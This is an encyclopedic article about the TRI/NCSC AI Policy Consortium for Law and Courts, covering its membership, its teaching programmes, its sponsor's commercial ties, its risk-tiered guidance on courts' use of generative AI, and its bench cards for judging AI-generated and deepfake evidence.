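# The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts

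## The consortium, its members and its teaching

The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law and Courts is a joint project of two American organisations, the National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute (TRI). Since 2024 it has taught judges and court staff about artificial intelligence (AI) and recommended policies to courts. Most of its work concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Courts are not required to follow its guidance.

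NCSC is a nonprofit in Williamsburg, Virginia, unrelated to the British cyber security agency with the same initials. The Conference of Chief Justices, an association of the states' top judges, founded it in 1971 with Warren Burger, then chief justice of the United States. It does research, runs training and advises on management and technology for the state courts. Those courts handle roughly 70 million cases a year, according to NCSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). TRI is the research and events arm of Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency and sells legal research and AI products. These include Westlaw, a legal research service that US courts have long used, and CoCounsel, an AI assistant for legal work.

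By early 2024, lawyers and members of the public were using AI to write court papers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. These models can write a fluent legal argument and support it with a case that does not exist. False output presented as fact is called a hallucination. The states were each working out their own response. Law360 reported that Florida's state bar had approved ethics guidelines on generative AI in January 2024 and that the Illinois Supreme Court had formed a task force. Court leaders wanted a more uniform approach. In the State Justice Institute's *Response Team will Assist Courts with AI Policy and Practice*, Justin Forkner, chief administrative officer of the Indiana Supreme Court, spoke of developing model rules for disclosing and certifying the use of AI in court papers.

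### Founding and mission

The partners announced the consortium on 27 June 2024. In the press release, Thomson Reuters (2024) set out three questions for it: how generative AI will affect legal practice and the courts, how AI could increase access to justice, and which policies would protect the rule of law from any ill effects. Four working groups, then called workstreams, covered governance and ethics, workforce readiness, rules and practices, and access to justice.

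A second release, on 7 August, reported the inaugural meeting and gave the reasoning in more detail. Thomson Reuters (2024) argued that society benefits from courts partly because they are stable and predictable, but that the same qualities make them slow to adapt when technology changes fast. The partners hoped that much of the benefit would go to self-represented litigants, people who go to court without a lawyer. They thought generative AI could "dramatically improve access to justice" for people whom the system serves badly. They offered no evidence for this, and there was probably little at that stage.

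The mission statement in NCSC's *Our Mission & Members* sets two goals. The first is to educate judges and other legal professionals so that judges can make informed decisions about adopting and using AI. The second is to make US courts "the trusted leader on responsible judicial AI adoption across the world". The goals are in slight tension, because leading in adoption requires courts to adopt some AI tools, and an informed judge might decide against one. In October 2025, *AI Challenges and Opportunities for the Judiciary* (Clement, Iannacci and Warren, 2025) presented a later, slightly less ambitious version of the mission, which claimed leadership only for US state courts and left out the rest of the world.

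### Members

Each sponsor supplied one of the original co-chairs: Mike Abbott, then head of TRI, and Mary McQueen, then president of NCSC. Eight members joined them at the launch. By the time of the *2024 NCSC Annual Report*, there were thirteen members, not counting the co-chairs.

| Kind of member | First members, June 2024 | Later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Anna Blackburne-Rigsby (District of Columbia Court of Appeals); J. Michelle Childs (US Court of Appeals, DC Circuit); Beth Walker (West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals) | Lord Justice James Dingemans (UK Court of Appeal); Faye McWatt (Superior Court of Ontario) |
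| Court administrators | None | Ron Gordon (Utah); David Slayton (Los Angeles County) |
| Legal academics | Gary Marchant (Arizona State University); Andrew Perlman (Suffolk University) | Megan Carpenter (University of New Hampshire) |
| Heads of legal organisations and firms | James Duff (Supreme Court Historical Society); Bridget McCormack (American Arbitration Association); Jami McKeon (the law firm Morgan Lewis) | None |

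The additions filled a gap, since nobody among the first eight had the job of running a court system. But none of the thirteen was an American trial judge, although trial judges are the first to see a dubious exhibit or an invented citation. The consortium seems to have noticed this, since by October 2025 Clement and colleagues described a steering committee of trial and appellate judges, academics, attorneys and industry representatives.

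The working groups, which produce the guidance, draw on more than 75 participants, by NCSC's 2025 count, from technology, law, courts and universities in several countries. One example is Kristen Sonday, chief executive of Paladin and a member of the access-to-justice group. Her article in *Trends in State Courts 2025* (Campbell, Holtzclaw and Keller, eds., 2025) describes the making of Roxanne, a chatbot that tells New York tenants which repairs they can demand. The team tested Roxanne for more than six months and aimed for over 95 percent accuracy, and lawyers checked and updated the answers before clients received them. Sonday then sets out ten steps for legal aid groups that want to build something similar, starting with the problem and choosing a tool at step five.

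It is harder to establish who leads the consortium today. McQueen retired in May 2025 after 20 years at NCSC, and Elizabeth Clement, a former chief justice of Michigan, succeeded her as president. Clement has publicly presented the consortium's work with Zachary Warren of TRI, so she may well have taken over McQueen's position as chair, but neither TRI nor NCSC appears to have announced it. Abbott may have left his position too, since the profile page *Mike Abbott* at the World Economic Forum gives him a different title at Thomson Reuters. The consortium's current home page, NCSC's *TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts*, lists no chairs or members, so a court that wants to know who is behind a recommendation must rely on the document itself to list its authors.

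### Webinars, a course and a sandbox

The consortium teaches mostly through a monthly webinar. The first, on 28 August 2024, covered the fundamentals of AI in US courts, and more than 1,000 people registered for it, according to Thomson Reuters' *AI Policy Consortium Kicks Off Educational Series* (2024). Jake Heller, head of product for CoCounsel, and Jake Porway, an AI consultant to NCSC, hosted it. That autumn, David Sachar, who directs NCSC's Center for Judicial Ethics, and Carter Cousineau, an executive for responsible AI at Thomson Reuters, gave two sessions on ethics. In November, Valerie McConnell of CoCounsel and Catherine Sanders Reach of the North Carolina Bar Association taught prompt engineering, which means wording a request so that an AI system gives a useful answer.

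After these introductions, the series turned to narrower subjects. A December 2024 session showed how state courts were already using AI, and later ones covered AI-generated evidence and the rules against practising law without a licence. In January 2026 the consortium brought together court leaders and legal aid organisations to discuss whether courts should help people without lawyers use general-purpose chatbots well. Many already rely on these chatbots, according to the State Justice Institute's *AI Tools, Self-Represented Litigants, and the Future of Access to Justice*. Holland & Knight's *Navigating the AI Landscape* (2026) announced that Mark Francis, a data privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, would be on the panel for the February session on best practices for legal professionals. Another 2026 webinar covered agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

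NCSC counted five webinars and over 3,400 sign-ups in 2024, and twelve webinars and more than 6,000 registrants in 2025. These numbers show real interest in the subject among people who work in and around courts, but the partners have not published how many people watched or what they learned. The closest thing to an evaluation is a pair of audience comments that Cousineau (2024), in *AI and the Courts Webinar Series*, picked from her own sessions. One attendee felt "a little less fearful about AI", but that does not show whether court staff can now spot a false citation.

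The consortium's second teaching project is a free online course, AI Literacy for Courts, which the workforce readiness group created. The State Justice Institute's *AI Literacy Curriculum Assists Judges, Court Personnel in Implementing AI Responsibly* describes more than 20 resources, including videos, reports, guidance documents and self-check questions. Eight are for everyone, and the rest are divided into separate paths for judges, administrators, staff attorneys, court reporters, clerks and interpreters. The shared material includes data privacy, fairness and human oversight, while more advanced material covers how to prevent hallucinations and deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. The separate paths make sense because an interpreter checking a machine translation needs different knowledge from a judge ruling on a suspicious video.

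The course was online by 24 October 2025, when Clement and colleagues showed a link to it. The consortium formally introduced it in a webinar on 19 November. There seem to be no public figures for how many people have started or finished it.

A third project, the AI Sandbox, let judges and court staff learn by using a private chatbot, which the consortium opened in January 2025. According to NCSC's *AI sandbox*, the chatbot was based on ChatGPT and kept users' data inside NCSC's own Microsoft cloud. Users could try example prompts from a library or upload a document and ask for a summary with citations. Even in this closed system, they were to enter only publicly available information. Andre Assumpcao, the NCSC data scientist who worked on the sandbox, said in NCSC's *AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff* (2025) that some courts were hesitant to use public AI tools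 or did not know where to start.

The sandbox has since closed. In an undated notice, *NCSC's ongoing commitment to helping courts navigate AI*, NCSC explained that courts had become more comfortable with AI tools and that the consortium wanted to concentrate on education and practical tools. Martin (2026), however, argued in *An AI Playground for the Courts* that judges' AI options are unsatisfactory and that a secure sandbox for testing the most advanced models, under the judiciary's own control, would be better.

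### Other projects with similar names

NCSC does a good deal of AI work outside the consortium, which is easily mistaken for the consortium's. Before the consortium came the AI Rapid Response Team, which the Conference of Chief Justices and the Conference of State Court Administrators created in late 2023, with support from NCSC staff, to collect court orders and rules on AI and to draft model guidance. The team was thus an arm of the state judiciaries and, unlike the consortium, had no corporate partner in its name. NCSC's *NCSC Resources and Other Articles* lists six pieces of interim guidance from the team, on matters from internal AI policies to deepfakes. They date from February to June 2024, before the consortium's first meeting. Blackburne-Rigsby, who co-chaired the team with Forkner, was also one of the consortium's first members.

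*AI Readiness for the State Courts* is a separate guide that helps courts prepare for AI, choose projects and vet vendors. The State Justice Institute, which funds improvements in state courts, paid for the guide, and a dedicated workgroup wrote it (State Justice Institute, 2025). The consortium's ideas informed how NCSC used the guide, and the consortium hosted a webinar for the workgroup to demonstrate it. NCSC has used the guide in consulting work, for example with the courts of the District of Columbia and Idaho.

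The Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium is separate from the TRI/NCSC consortium. Judges from Colorado, Louisiana and Texas launched it as an educational forum for judges only, according to Law360's *Judges In Colo., La. And Texas Launch Judge-Only AI Forum*. That rule would exclude most members of the TRI/NCSC consortium, including everyone from Thomson Reuters. Relations still look friendly, since TRI interviewed the three founding judges for its podcast in *How a new judicial consortium plans to address the impact of AI* (2026).

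### The sponsor's commercial interest

Thomson Reuters sells AI to the people whom the consortium teaches. In April 2025 it won a multi-year contract with the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which supports the federal judiciary. The contract lets more than 25,000 legal professionals use Westlaw and CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel to be provided* (2025) did not disclose the terms. *Thomson Reuters signs multi-year contract to provide US Federal Courts*, in the trade publication Legal IT Insider, noted that the courts had long used Westlaw but that the generative AI was new. Thomson Reuters says that 47 state courts also use CoCounsel. In September 2026 the company added a version of CoCounsel for judges and clerks in trial, appellate and supreme courts.

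The consortium's teaching has several links to Thomson Reuters' commercial business. Thomson Reuters employees helped present each of the first four webinars, and people from the CoCounsel business filled two of the four presenters' slots. The research has also appeared in marketing. In July 2025 TRI published a survey of state courts, conducted with the consortium's help, in which 68 percent reported staff shortages. The same figure appears in *AI redefines state courts*, a Thomson Reuters promotional paper that presents AI as a remedy for those shortages.

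None of this proves that the advice is slanted, and some facts suggest that it isn't. The sandbox ran on ChatGPT, although Thomson Reuters had its own assistant to promote. Next to the first webinar, NCSC's *Education Center* listed a Stanford University study of whether the leading AI legal research tools are free of hallucinations, even though Thomson Reuters sells such tools. The more plausible worry is that everyone involved assumes courts should adopt AI. A vendor gains when they do, whichever product the teacher uses as an example, and advice on how to adopt a tool responsibly can leave little room to ask whether a court needs it.

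The partners disclose their relationship by including the company's name in the consortium's title and giving each presenter's employer in webinar announcements. Neither partner seems to have published the consortium's budget or how they share its costs. NCSC's 2024 report lists four corporations that gave the centre at least $25,000 that year: Thomson Reuters, ExxonMobil, Johnson & Johnson and Microsoft. It does not connect Thomson Reuters' gift with the consortium. The 2025 report includes thanks to individual donors but no list of corporate ones. It lists a Thomson Reuters vice president, Thomas Leighton, as a member of NCSC's General Counsel Committee, where corporate lawyers discuss judicial issues with the centre's experts.

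Besides Thomson Reuters, the legal AI company Clio has a connection to the consortium through Bridget McCormack, one of the consortium's first eight members. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported in September 2026 that Clio had hired her as general manager of its judiciary business. Without a current roster, outsiders can't tell whether she is still a member.

No published criticism of the partnership appears to exist. NCSC calls itself a "trusted, independent advisor" to court leaders in *NCSC's national leadership on AI in the courts draws major media attention*, though not in response to criticism. The lack of criticism is weak evidence that observers are content, because hardly any outsiders have examined the arrangement. Even the launch seems to have received no independent news coverage. *National Center for State Courts, Thomson Reuters Institute Form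 Strategic AI Partnership*, published on Thomson Reuters' own blog, Legal Current, repeats the official release, and a podcast that discussed the partnership came from the American Arbitration Association, which McCormack then led. The Washington Post, NBC News and The New York Times have since consulted NCSC's staff about AI in the courts, including judges' use of AI, an Alaskan probate chatbot and faked video evidence.

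## Guidance on using AI tools in courts

The consortium's general advice on AI tools is in two documents. The TRI/NCSC AI Policy Consortium's *Principles and Practices for Using AI Responsibly and Effectively in Courts* (2025), published in February, is a guide for judges and court staff who use AI. The AI Policy Consortium for Law & Courts' *Key Considerations for the Use of Generative AI Tools in Legal Practice and Courts* (2025) followed in August and deals mainly with how courts and lawyers should choose their tools. Both documents sort uses of AI into four levels of risk (minimal, moderate, high and unacceptable) and base the amount of human checking on how much harm an error could do.

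### The February 2025 guide

The governance and ethics working group wrote the first guide. Its minimal-risk uses include using the AI in ordinary word processors, summarizing meetings, writing first drafts of emails and retrieving data from routine court filings. These uses need a human-on-the-loop, someone who supervises the tool's output in general. *Generative AI in legal* (Runyon, 2025) gives the example of a clerk who monitors software that extracts data for a case management system and spot-checks the results.

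Moderate-risk uses include legal research on a reliable platform and, in this first version, drafting a judicial opinion. They need a human in the loop to verify the citations and the quality of the text before anyone relies on it. High-risk uses are those that may affect a person's rights, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. For these, the human must also make the final decision. The working group considered it unacceptable to automate decisions about life and death, family relations, incarceration, health or housing, and advised courts not to use AI for these at all.

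The levels are only a starting point, because the same error can matter more in one court than in another. Dan Linna of Northwestern University, a member of the working group, warned that a tool that seems low-impact can do more harm than expected. Runyon (2025), in *Risk assessment and ethical guardrails*, reports his advice that courts discuss how accurate they expect a tool to be and the consequences of its mistakes before using it.

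The guide's seven principles are human oversight, accuracy, privacy, transparency, fairness, training and the avoidance of plagiarism. Under these principles, contracts with vendors should settle who owns the data a court enters, and courts should make sure that no vendor trains its AI on sensitive information. A chatbot for the public must disclose that it uses generative AI. Before adopting a high-risk tool, a court should consult the people the tool would affect most.

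The plagiarism principle is the weakest of the seven. The working group correctly warned that language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. It recommended citing the AI's output like any other source, with the prompt included in the citation. But a judge who credits ChatGPT for a sentence that the model copied from a law review has still not credited the law review. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with the transparency principle, which requires courts to disclose AI assistance only "when appropriate".

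The guide includes nine questions for a court to work through before adopting any tool. The first cover the problem the court wants to solve and the level of risk. Others cover whom a failure would harm, what evidence shows the tool solves the problem, whether anyone has tested it enough and whether it will stay useful without updates. These questions are probably the most useful part of the guide, because they give a court grounds to turn a tool down. The working group recommended that courts adopting a tool start with low-risk tasks, write a policy and review the results regularly.

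The guide ends with a self-assessment checklist of 33 yes-or-no questions in seven sections. Users count the "no" answers in each section. Zero indicates "excellent compliance", one or two mean the area needs attention, and three or more mean it needs significant improvements. Users then set a deadline for closing each gap and repeat the assessment after 30 days and every quarter after that.

The questions are good reminders, but the scoring is crude because every question has the same weight. Someone who has put confidential information into a public chatbot can get the same middle score for data security as someone who hasn't read a tool's terms of service. The accuracy section has only three questions, so a judge who neither verifies citations nor has a process for checking facts can still avoid the worst score. The checklist also includes a question about whether users personally verify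 all AI-generated content before using it in court work, which is a stricter standard than the general supervision the same guide requires for minimal-risk uses.

### What changed in August 2025

Six months later, the consortium kept the four levels but gave each of them a fuller test.

| Level | Test in August 2025 | Examples | Main change since February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Legal harm is very unlikely, and a person can easily check the output | Meeting summaries, routine dashboards, kiosks that give directions in a courthouse | More examples |
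| Moderate | The output informs legal work, but careful review would usually catch and fix a mistake | Legal research, transcription, routine procedural filings | No longer includes drafting opinions |
| High | The AI interprets or applies the law in a way that could affect rights or the result of a case | Substantive briefs and opinions, predictions of reoffending | Now includes drafting opinions |
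| Unacceptable | Human oversight cannot make the use appropriate | Automated final decisions on incarceration or housing, judging a witness's credibility | The ban applies even with a human in the loop |

Moving opinion drafting from moderate to high risk corrects a mistake. In February, the working group had defined high risk by the effect on a person's rights, and few documents affect rights more than a judge's opinion. The change affects judges' work less than it might seem, because both risk levels require a human-in-the-loop. It matters more for the choice of tool, because the consortium wants courts to test high-risk tools more rigorously.

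The August paper corrects the risk level for opinion drafting without mentioning that the earlier guide had set a different one. The web page that introduces the earlier guide, NCSC's *Principles & practices for AI use in courts*, still lists opinion drafting as moderate risk.

The August paper's position on opinion drafting has a more serious problem. The consortium allows it as a high-risk use, but treats AI as unacceptable where even a first draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously", and any first draft might do that. A judge who reads a fluent argument for the landlord before thinking about the tenant's case may find the landlord's side more natural, and checking every citation afterwards would not remove the effect. The February guide had already warned that polished output invites too much trust.

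The two rules are compatible if the judge decides the case first and then uses AI only to write up the reasons. Alternatively, the word "improperly" may exempt ordinary drafting, but the consortium does not explain what would make an influence improper. Courts can currently cite one passage to allow AI drafting and the other to ban it.

Bowon Kwon, a judge of the IP High Court of Korea, suggested a simpler test when the consortium presented the paper in a webinar. According to Runyon, Kwon advised judges to ask whether they would delegate the task to another person, and whether they would be comfortable doing so publicly. If not, they probably shouldn't delegate it to an AI. The test does not settle whether judges should use AI to draft opinions. American judges openly let law clerks write first drafts, so AI drafting would seem to pass. The difference is that a judge can question a clerk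 about how they wrote the draft, and a clerk can lose the job over an invented case.

The webinar's speakers also stressed that a tool's risk level can change with its use. A scheduling tool is normally minimal risk but becomes high risk in an urgent national security case, and a translation tool becomes riskier once a judge relies on it to make a decision. The August paper adds the example of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to exchange information with other software. Courts can now use it to connect AI tools to their data, which can save work but also creates more ways for confidential information to leak.

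### A pretrial risk score under both documents

Suppose a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Software uses the defendant's record to estimate how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Both documents classify this as a high-risk use. The judge may consider the estimate but must review it critically and make the decision. Under the February guide, courts should also monitor such tools especially closely, because developers may have trained them on biased data.

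If the software itself released everyone whose score was below a certain number, it would automate a decision about incarceration, which both documents rule out.

The documents differ on an intermediate case, in which the software decides and a judge signs off on each result. Under the February document, a court could have argued that the signature put a human in the loop and made the system only high risk. The August paper rules out this argument by stating that AI should not make such decisions even under human supervision.

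In practice, the permitted system can be hard to distinguish from the forbidden one. If a judge has a few minutes for each defendant and almost always follows the score, the software is in effect deciding who is released. A court could check for this by recording how often its judges depart from the score, but neither document recommends it. The clause on subconscious influence makes the distinction even harder to draw, because a risk score is meant to influence the judge.

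It is also unclear how much of the August paper applies to these scores, because many of them come from fairly simple statistical formulas and the paper defines a legal AI tool as software that uses generative AI. A court with an older scoring system can use the paper's risk level but may be unsure whether the detailed requirements for tools apply.

### What the August paper asks of tools

The consortium says that tools designed for legal work "must be trained on comprehensive, curated legal datasets" and that developers should document where the data came from. For high-risk tools, the data must cover basic fields such as contracts and constitutional law, the statutes and court rules of the relevant jurisdiction, professional ethics, and practical skills such as legal writing.

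Before a court uses a tool, someone should test it on standard legal tasks. For moderate-risk and high-risk tools, several lawyers who know the subject and the jurisdiction should check the test questions and answer key. Testing should continue after the tool is in use because both the law and AI models change. Research and drafting tools must also incorporate new statutes and cases in nearly real time and identify law that no longer applies.

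The consortium advises courts to measure how often a tool hallucinates and set specific thresholds, especially for tools that handle sensitive data or produce critical output. It does not suggest a number or explain what to count, though a low error rate per citation can still mean a high error rate per brief. If one citation in a hundred is false and the errors are independent, a brief with thirty citations has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one false citation.

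The consortium proposes pilot programmes in which bar associations, law teachers and technology companies would test AI systems on simulated legal work and give them a credential. It also wants open sets of test questions, which would let courts compare products without relying on vendors. But vendors could train their products on the published questions. The consortium foresaw this and asked for questions that keep changing. It could have gone further and proposed that an independent body publish old questions and keep the current ones secret, as examiners do with the bar exam.

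A small county court cannot do much of this alone. The August paper allows users who do not understand how a tool works to rely on an evaluation by "an independent, trusted source", but a court would first have to find such a source. NCSC may eventually help. In its notice about the end of the AI Sandbox, it announced a year of work on "common infrastructure" that would help assess AI in the courts, but gave no further detail.

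To prevent hallucinations, the paper suggests building instructions such as "don't make up case law" into a tool. This safeguard is surprisingly weak. It may make a model more cautious, but it gives the model no new way to check whether a case exists. Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) quotes Pablo Arredondo, a vice president for CoCounsel, who explains that the same process produces both good answers and hallucinations. The paper's other suggestion, linking each claim to its source, is much better because a reader can open the link. The consortium also makes clear that users are always responsible for accuracy.

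### Does the training-data rule still make sense?

The rule made more sense when the main alternative to a legal research product was a chatbot that answered from its training data alone. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist and lawyer at the University of Waterloo, warns in the Thomson Reuters report that a public chatbot will probably be right about a famous case such as Roe v. Wade but will probably invent a case if asked for an obscure Tennessee one about nuisance.

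A general-purpose model without special training can also reduce that problem by searching a legal database and reading the case before it answers, and the leading models of 2026 can do this. Like special training, this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, does not guarantee accuracy. Super Lawyers' *AI Hallucination in Legal Practice* cites a Stanford University study in which AI tools that used it still gave incorrect information 17 to 34 percent of the time. Those figures come from an older generation of tools and are weak evidence of how often today's models are wrong, but they are a good reason to test a product whatever its vendor says about the data behind it.

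The rule also has an odd scope. The paper's definition of a legal AI tool covers any generative AI software that helps with legal tasks, which would include ChatGPT when a clerk uses it for research. Yet the training requirement applies only to tools "specifically designed for legal use cases", so a specialised product must meet a condition that does not apply to a general chatbot doing the same job. If courts extended the rule to general-purpose models, they often could not check compliance, because the developers do not publish their full training data.

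For a court choosing a tool in late 2026, good results on new questions about its own state's law would be better evidence of reliability than a description of the training data. The paper's testing requirements work for any kind of model and are still useful. The data requirement mostly helps companies that own large legal databases, including the consortium's sponsor, which tells courts in its marketing that "training data determines reliability".

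### Due diligence, an FAQ and advice on hallucinations

For more detail on choosing a tool, the August paper refers readers to NCSC's *Due diligence survey*, a questionnaire for vendors and for court staff who adopt or develop AI tools. The consortium created it to vet tools for its sandbox, which has since closed, and to guide courts' own decisions.

NCSC's *AI foundations in the courts* is an FAQ for courts that are new to AI. It covers privacy, bias, ethics and accessibility, and NCSC also recommends it for questions about budgets.

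The main rule in the consortium's guidance for lawyers on hallucinations is "never trust, always verify", which co-author Francis (2026) calls the cardinal rule in *A Legal Practitioner's Guide to AI and Hallucinations*. Besides invented cases, the most obvious danger, NCSC's *A legal practitioner's guide to AI & hallucinations* warns of real cases with distorted holdings, false information about filing requirements, and answers that blend the law of different jurisdictions. These errors are harder to catch because confirming that a case exists won't reveal them.

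The guidance advises lawyers to check every citation, statute, rule and claim, and to match their effort to a low, medium or high risk rating. It also recommends technical safeguards, such as running a question through several AI tools. This can expose disagreements, but two tools may make the same mistake.

Unlike the consortium, Thomson Reuters calls manual verification of every AI-generated citation "unrealistic at scale" in its report and recommends software that flags likely errors, although elsewhere it asks courts to verify all such citations independently. The consortium's stricter rule is right for a lawyer, who signs one brief at a time and is responsible for its contents. The argument about scale is more convincing for a court that receives thousands of filings, where software could identify the citations a clerk should check first.

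### Uptake and reception

The clearest use of the guidance is in NCSC's own work. *AI Readiness for the State Courts*, the September 2025 guide funded by the State Justice Institute, takes some of its definitions from the February guide and lists both documents as further reading. NCSC published the readiness guide and Omundson helped with both projects, so this is not independent endorsement. The State Justice Institute also features the consortium among its AI resources for courts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, hosts a copy of the February guide on its website, which shows some interest from outside the partnership.

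It is unclear how many courts have written the four levels into their own rules. The state policies quoted in the readiness guide usually regulate AI use in other ways. Maryland and South Carolina restrict staff to approved tools, and Connecticut requires a supervisor's approval for each use of a language model. Utah lists the permitted purposes, which include legal research and preparing draft documents. South Dakota's guidelines are stricter than the consortium's guidance on decision support, since they advise against using generative AI to make or recommend decisions.

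Some of the policies are older than the guidance, such as the rules Arizona adopted in October 2024, so these differences do not show that courts rejected the four levels. A list of approved tools is also easier to enforce than a scale of risk, because an employee can quickly check whether a tool is on it. But courts still have to decide which tasks an approved tool is fit for, and the consortium's levels could help them do so.

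The press seems to have paid little attention to either document. Most of the published discussion is in Runyon's two articles for the Thomson Reuters Institute. According to NCSC's *Key considerations for the use of GenAI tools in legal practice*, a Thomson Reuters director moderated the webinar on the August paper.

*Key Considerations for the Use of GenAI Tools in Legal Practice*, by the Cyberjustice Laboratory, a research centre in Montreal, is a friendly outside summary of the webinar. It adds a concern that the August paper does not discuss, which is that parties could use AI analysis of a judge's past rulings and writing style to tailor their arguments. It also confuses the two kinds of oversight by describing the human-on-the-loop as "active human engagement", the consortium's phrase for the human-in-the-loop. If specialists can mix up the terms, busy court staff probably will too,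 and some may then give a high-risk tool only the light supervision meant for a spellchecker.

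## Guidance on AI evidence and on AI legal advice

A court can choose the AI tools its own staff use, but it cannot stop a party from bringing in a faked recording or asking a chatbot for legal advice. The consortium's main guidance on evidence is a pair of bench cards from spring 2025, which are short lists of questions a judge can use during a hearing. In August 2025, it published a policy paper calling for states to loosen their rules on who may give legal advice.

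### Two kinds of AI evidence

The cards divide AI evidence by whether the party offering it admits that AI played a part. NCSC's *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence* gives the example of a photo or audio recording that someone has openly enhanced. An accident reconstruction made with AI also counts as acknowledged. Evidence is unacknowledged when one party offers it as genuine and the other alleges that AI made or altered it, as with a suspected deepfake.

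The division makes sense because the two disputes depend on different facts. Everyone knows where the accident reconstruction came from, so the judge must decide whether the software's method is valid, reliable and unbiased. With a suspected deepfake, the judge must decide whether the recording is what the party says it is. *Deepfakes on trial* (Runyon, 2025) describes a case of each kind. In State of Washington v. Puloka, the court excluded an AI-enhanced video as unreliable. In Huang v. Tesla, a California court rejected a challenge to a video because the challenge rested on the vague possibility of a deepfake.

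Some evidence belongs in both categories, so the judge would need both cards. For example, a party may disclose that it used AI to remove background noise from a recording, while the other side says the software also changed the words.

NCSC's *AI-generated evidence* says each card has questions about the item's source, its chain of custody (who has held it and when), its metadata (the hidden record of when and how a device made the file) and how to verify it. The metadata may contradict what a party says about the item. BGR's *AI Generated Evidence Is Finding Its Way Into Courtrooms* says the card for detecting AI-made evidence has nine questions, including how the party obtained the item, what edits anyone has made and whether a forensic examination can confirm that it is real. NCSC also advises judges to weigh what AI evidence adds against the risk that it will sway jurors unfairly, and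 to consider appointing a neutral expert in technical cases.

A careful judge would ask many of these questions about any digital file. This is mostly an advantage, because a judge can ask them without knowing how the AI works. Another card, NCSC's *Assessing digital & AI evidence in warrant applications*, covers emergencies in which police rely on tools such as facial recognition.

### A disputed voicemail

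Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan and offers a voicemail in which the borrower promises to repay it. The borrower says someone cloned her voice. The lender does not admit to using AI, so the card for unacknowledged evidence applies.

Under the ordinary rules, it is easy for the lender to get the recording admitted. Runyon explains that the lender can call a witness who knows the borrower's voice, and the judge will usually admit the recording if a reasonable jury could find it genuine. Voice cloning makes this testimony much weaker, because a friend of the borrower might recognise a good clone as confidently as the real voice.

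Using the card, the judge would first ask how the lender got the recording rather than focus on how it sounds. If the recording is still on the phone that received it, an expert can examine the phone, and the phone company may have a record of the call. If the lender has only a copy that he emailed to himself, the judge would ask who had access to it, whether anyone edited it and what the metadata show.

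Maura Grossman, the Waterloo computer scientist and lawyer, suggests three more questions: whether the evidence is too good to be true, whether the original or the device is missing, and whether the explanation for its absence is complicated or implausible. For example, a voicemail that gives the exact sum and due date, from a phone that fell into a lake a week before trial, should worry a judge on all three counts.

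The borrower has to support her claim too. If she only points out that voice cloning is easy, the judge can admit the voicemail, much as the California court did with the video in Huang. Otherwise anyone could keep out a damaging recording by calling it fake, a problem known as the liar's dividend. Grossman expects courts to see these false claims before deepfakes. But if the borrower proves that she was on a flight without phone service at the time of the call, the dispute is real. Under the current federal rules, the jury would decide it if reasonable jurors could side with either party.

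Detection software probably won't settle whether a file is genuine. Grossman says that courts cannot yet rely on it, and that even human experts can offer only probabilities. In October 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* reported a similar warning from OpenAI, which itself makes generative AI. NCSC's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, written with CivAI, adds that the deepfake in Mendones, a California case, was discovered because its makers had used obsolete technology. As fakes improve, judges will have to depend more on where a file came from, which the card's questions are well suited to establishing.

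### What to tell a jury

The ninth webinar in the consortium's series, on 16 April 2025, was about deepfakes, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Deepfakes in Courtrooms*. NCSC's *AI evidence in jury trials* lists the panelists for a later webinar on juries as Grossman, California trial judge Erica Yew, and Jawwaad Johnson, who directs NCSC's Center for Jury Studies. Megan Carpenter, a consortium member, moderated.

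Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, reports the dilemma that Grossman described. If judges warn too much about deepfakes, jurors may become cynical and doubt genuine evidence. If judges give no guidance, jurors may inspect the evidence with improvised methods. A mistake is hard to undo, because people remember video and sound better than written testimony and cannot easily forget a convincing fake.

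The panel suggested fuller jury instructions, letting jurors ask questions about the AI, and training judges, lawyers and jurors to notice warning signs. Yew also proposed a list of experts that courts could call on, as they already do to assess whether a defendant is mentally fit for trial. The list is probably the most useful proposal, because the borrower in the voicemail case may be unable to pay for a forensic examination.

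More instructions alone will not resolve Grossman's dilemma, but a judge can reduce it by settling as much as possible before trial and by warning jurors only about items that someone has given a concrete reason to doubt. There is some precedent for this in United States v. Peterson, where a federal appeals court agreed that the trial judge could exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. Jurors who have seen deepfakes online will still bring their own suspicions.

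### The stalled federal rules

The bench cards help judges apply the existing rules of evidence but cannot change them. Federal rulemakers have studied AI for three years without amending the Federal Rules of Evidence. Those rules bind only federal courts, but many states model their own on them, so the delay also affects state judges, the consortium's main audience.

One proposal, Rule 707, covers acknowledged AI evidence. Rule 702 already requires an expert's methods to be reliable, but *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that the rule may not apply if a technician presents a program's output without knowing how the program works. Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standard.

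The committee collected public comments from August 2025 to February 2026, and they were mixed. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also found the rule too broad. A few commenters wanted to wait and see how AI developed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using machine-generated evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

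In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its result, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee then held the draft back for further study. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

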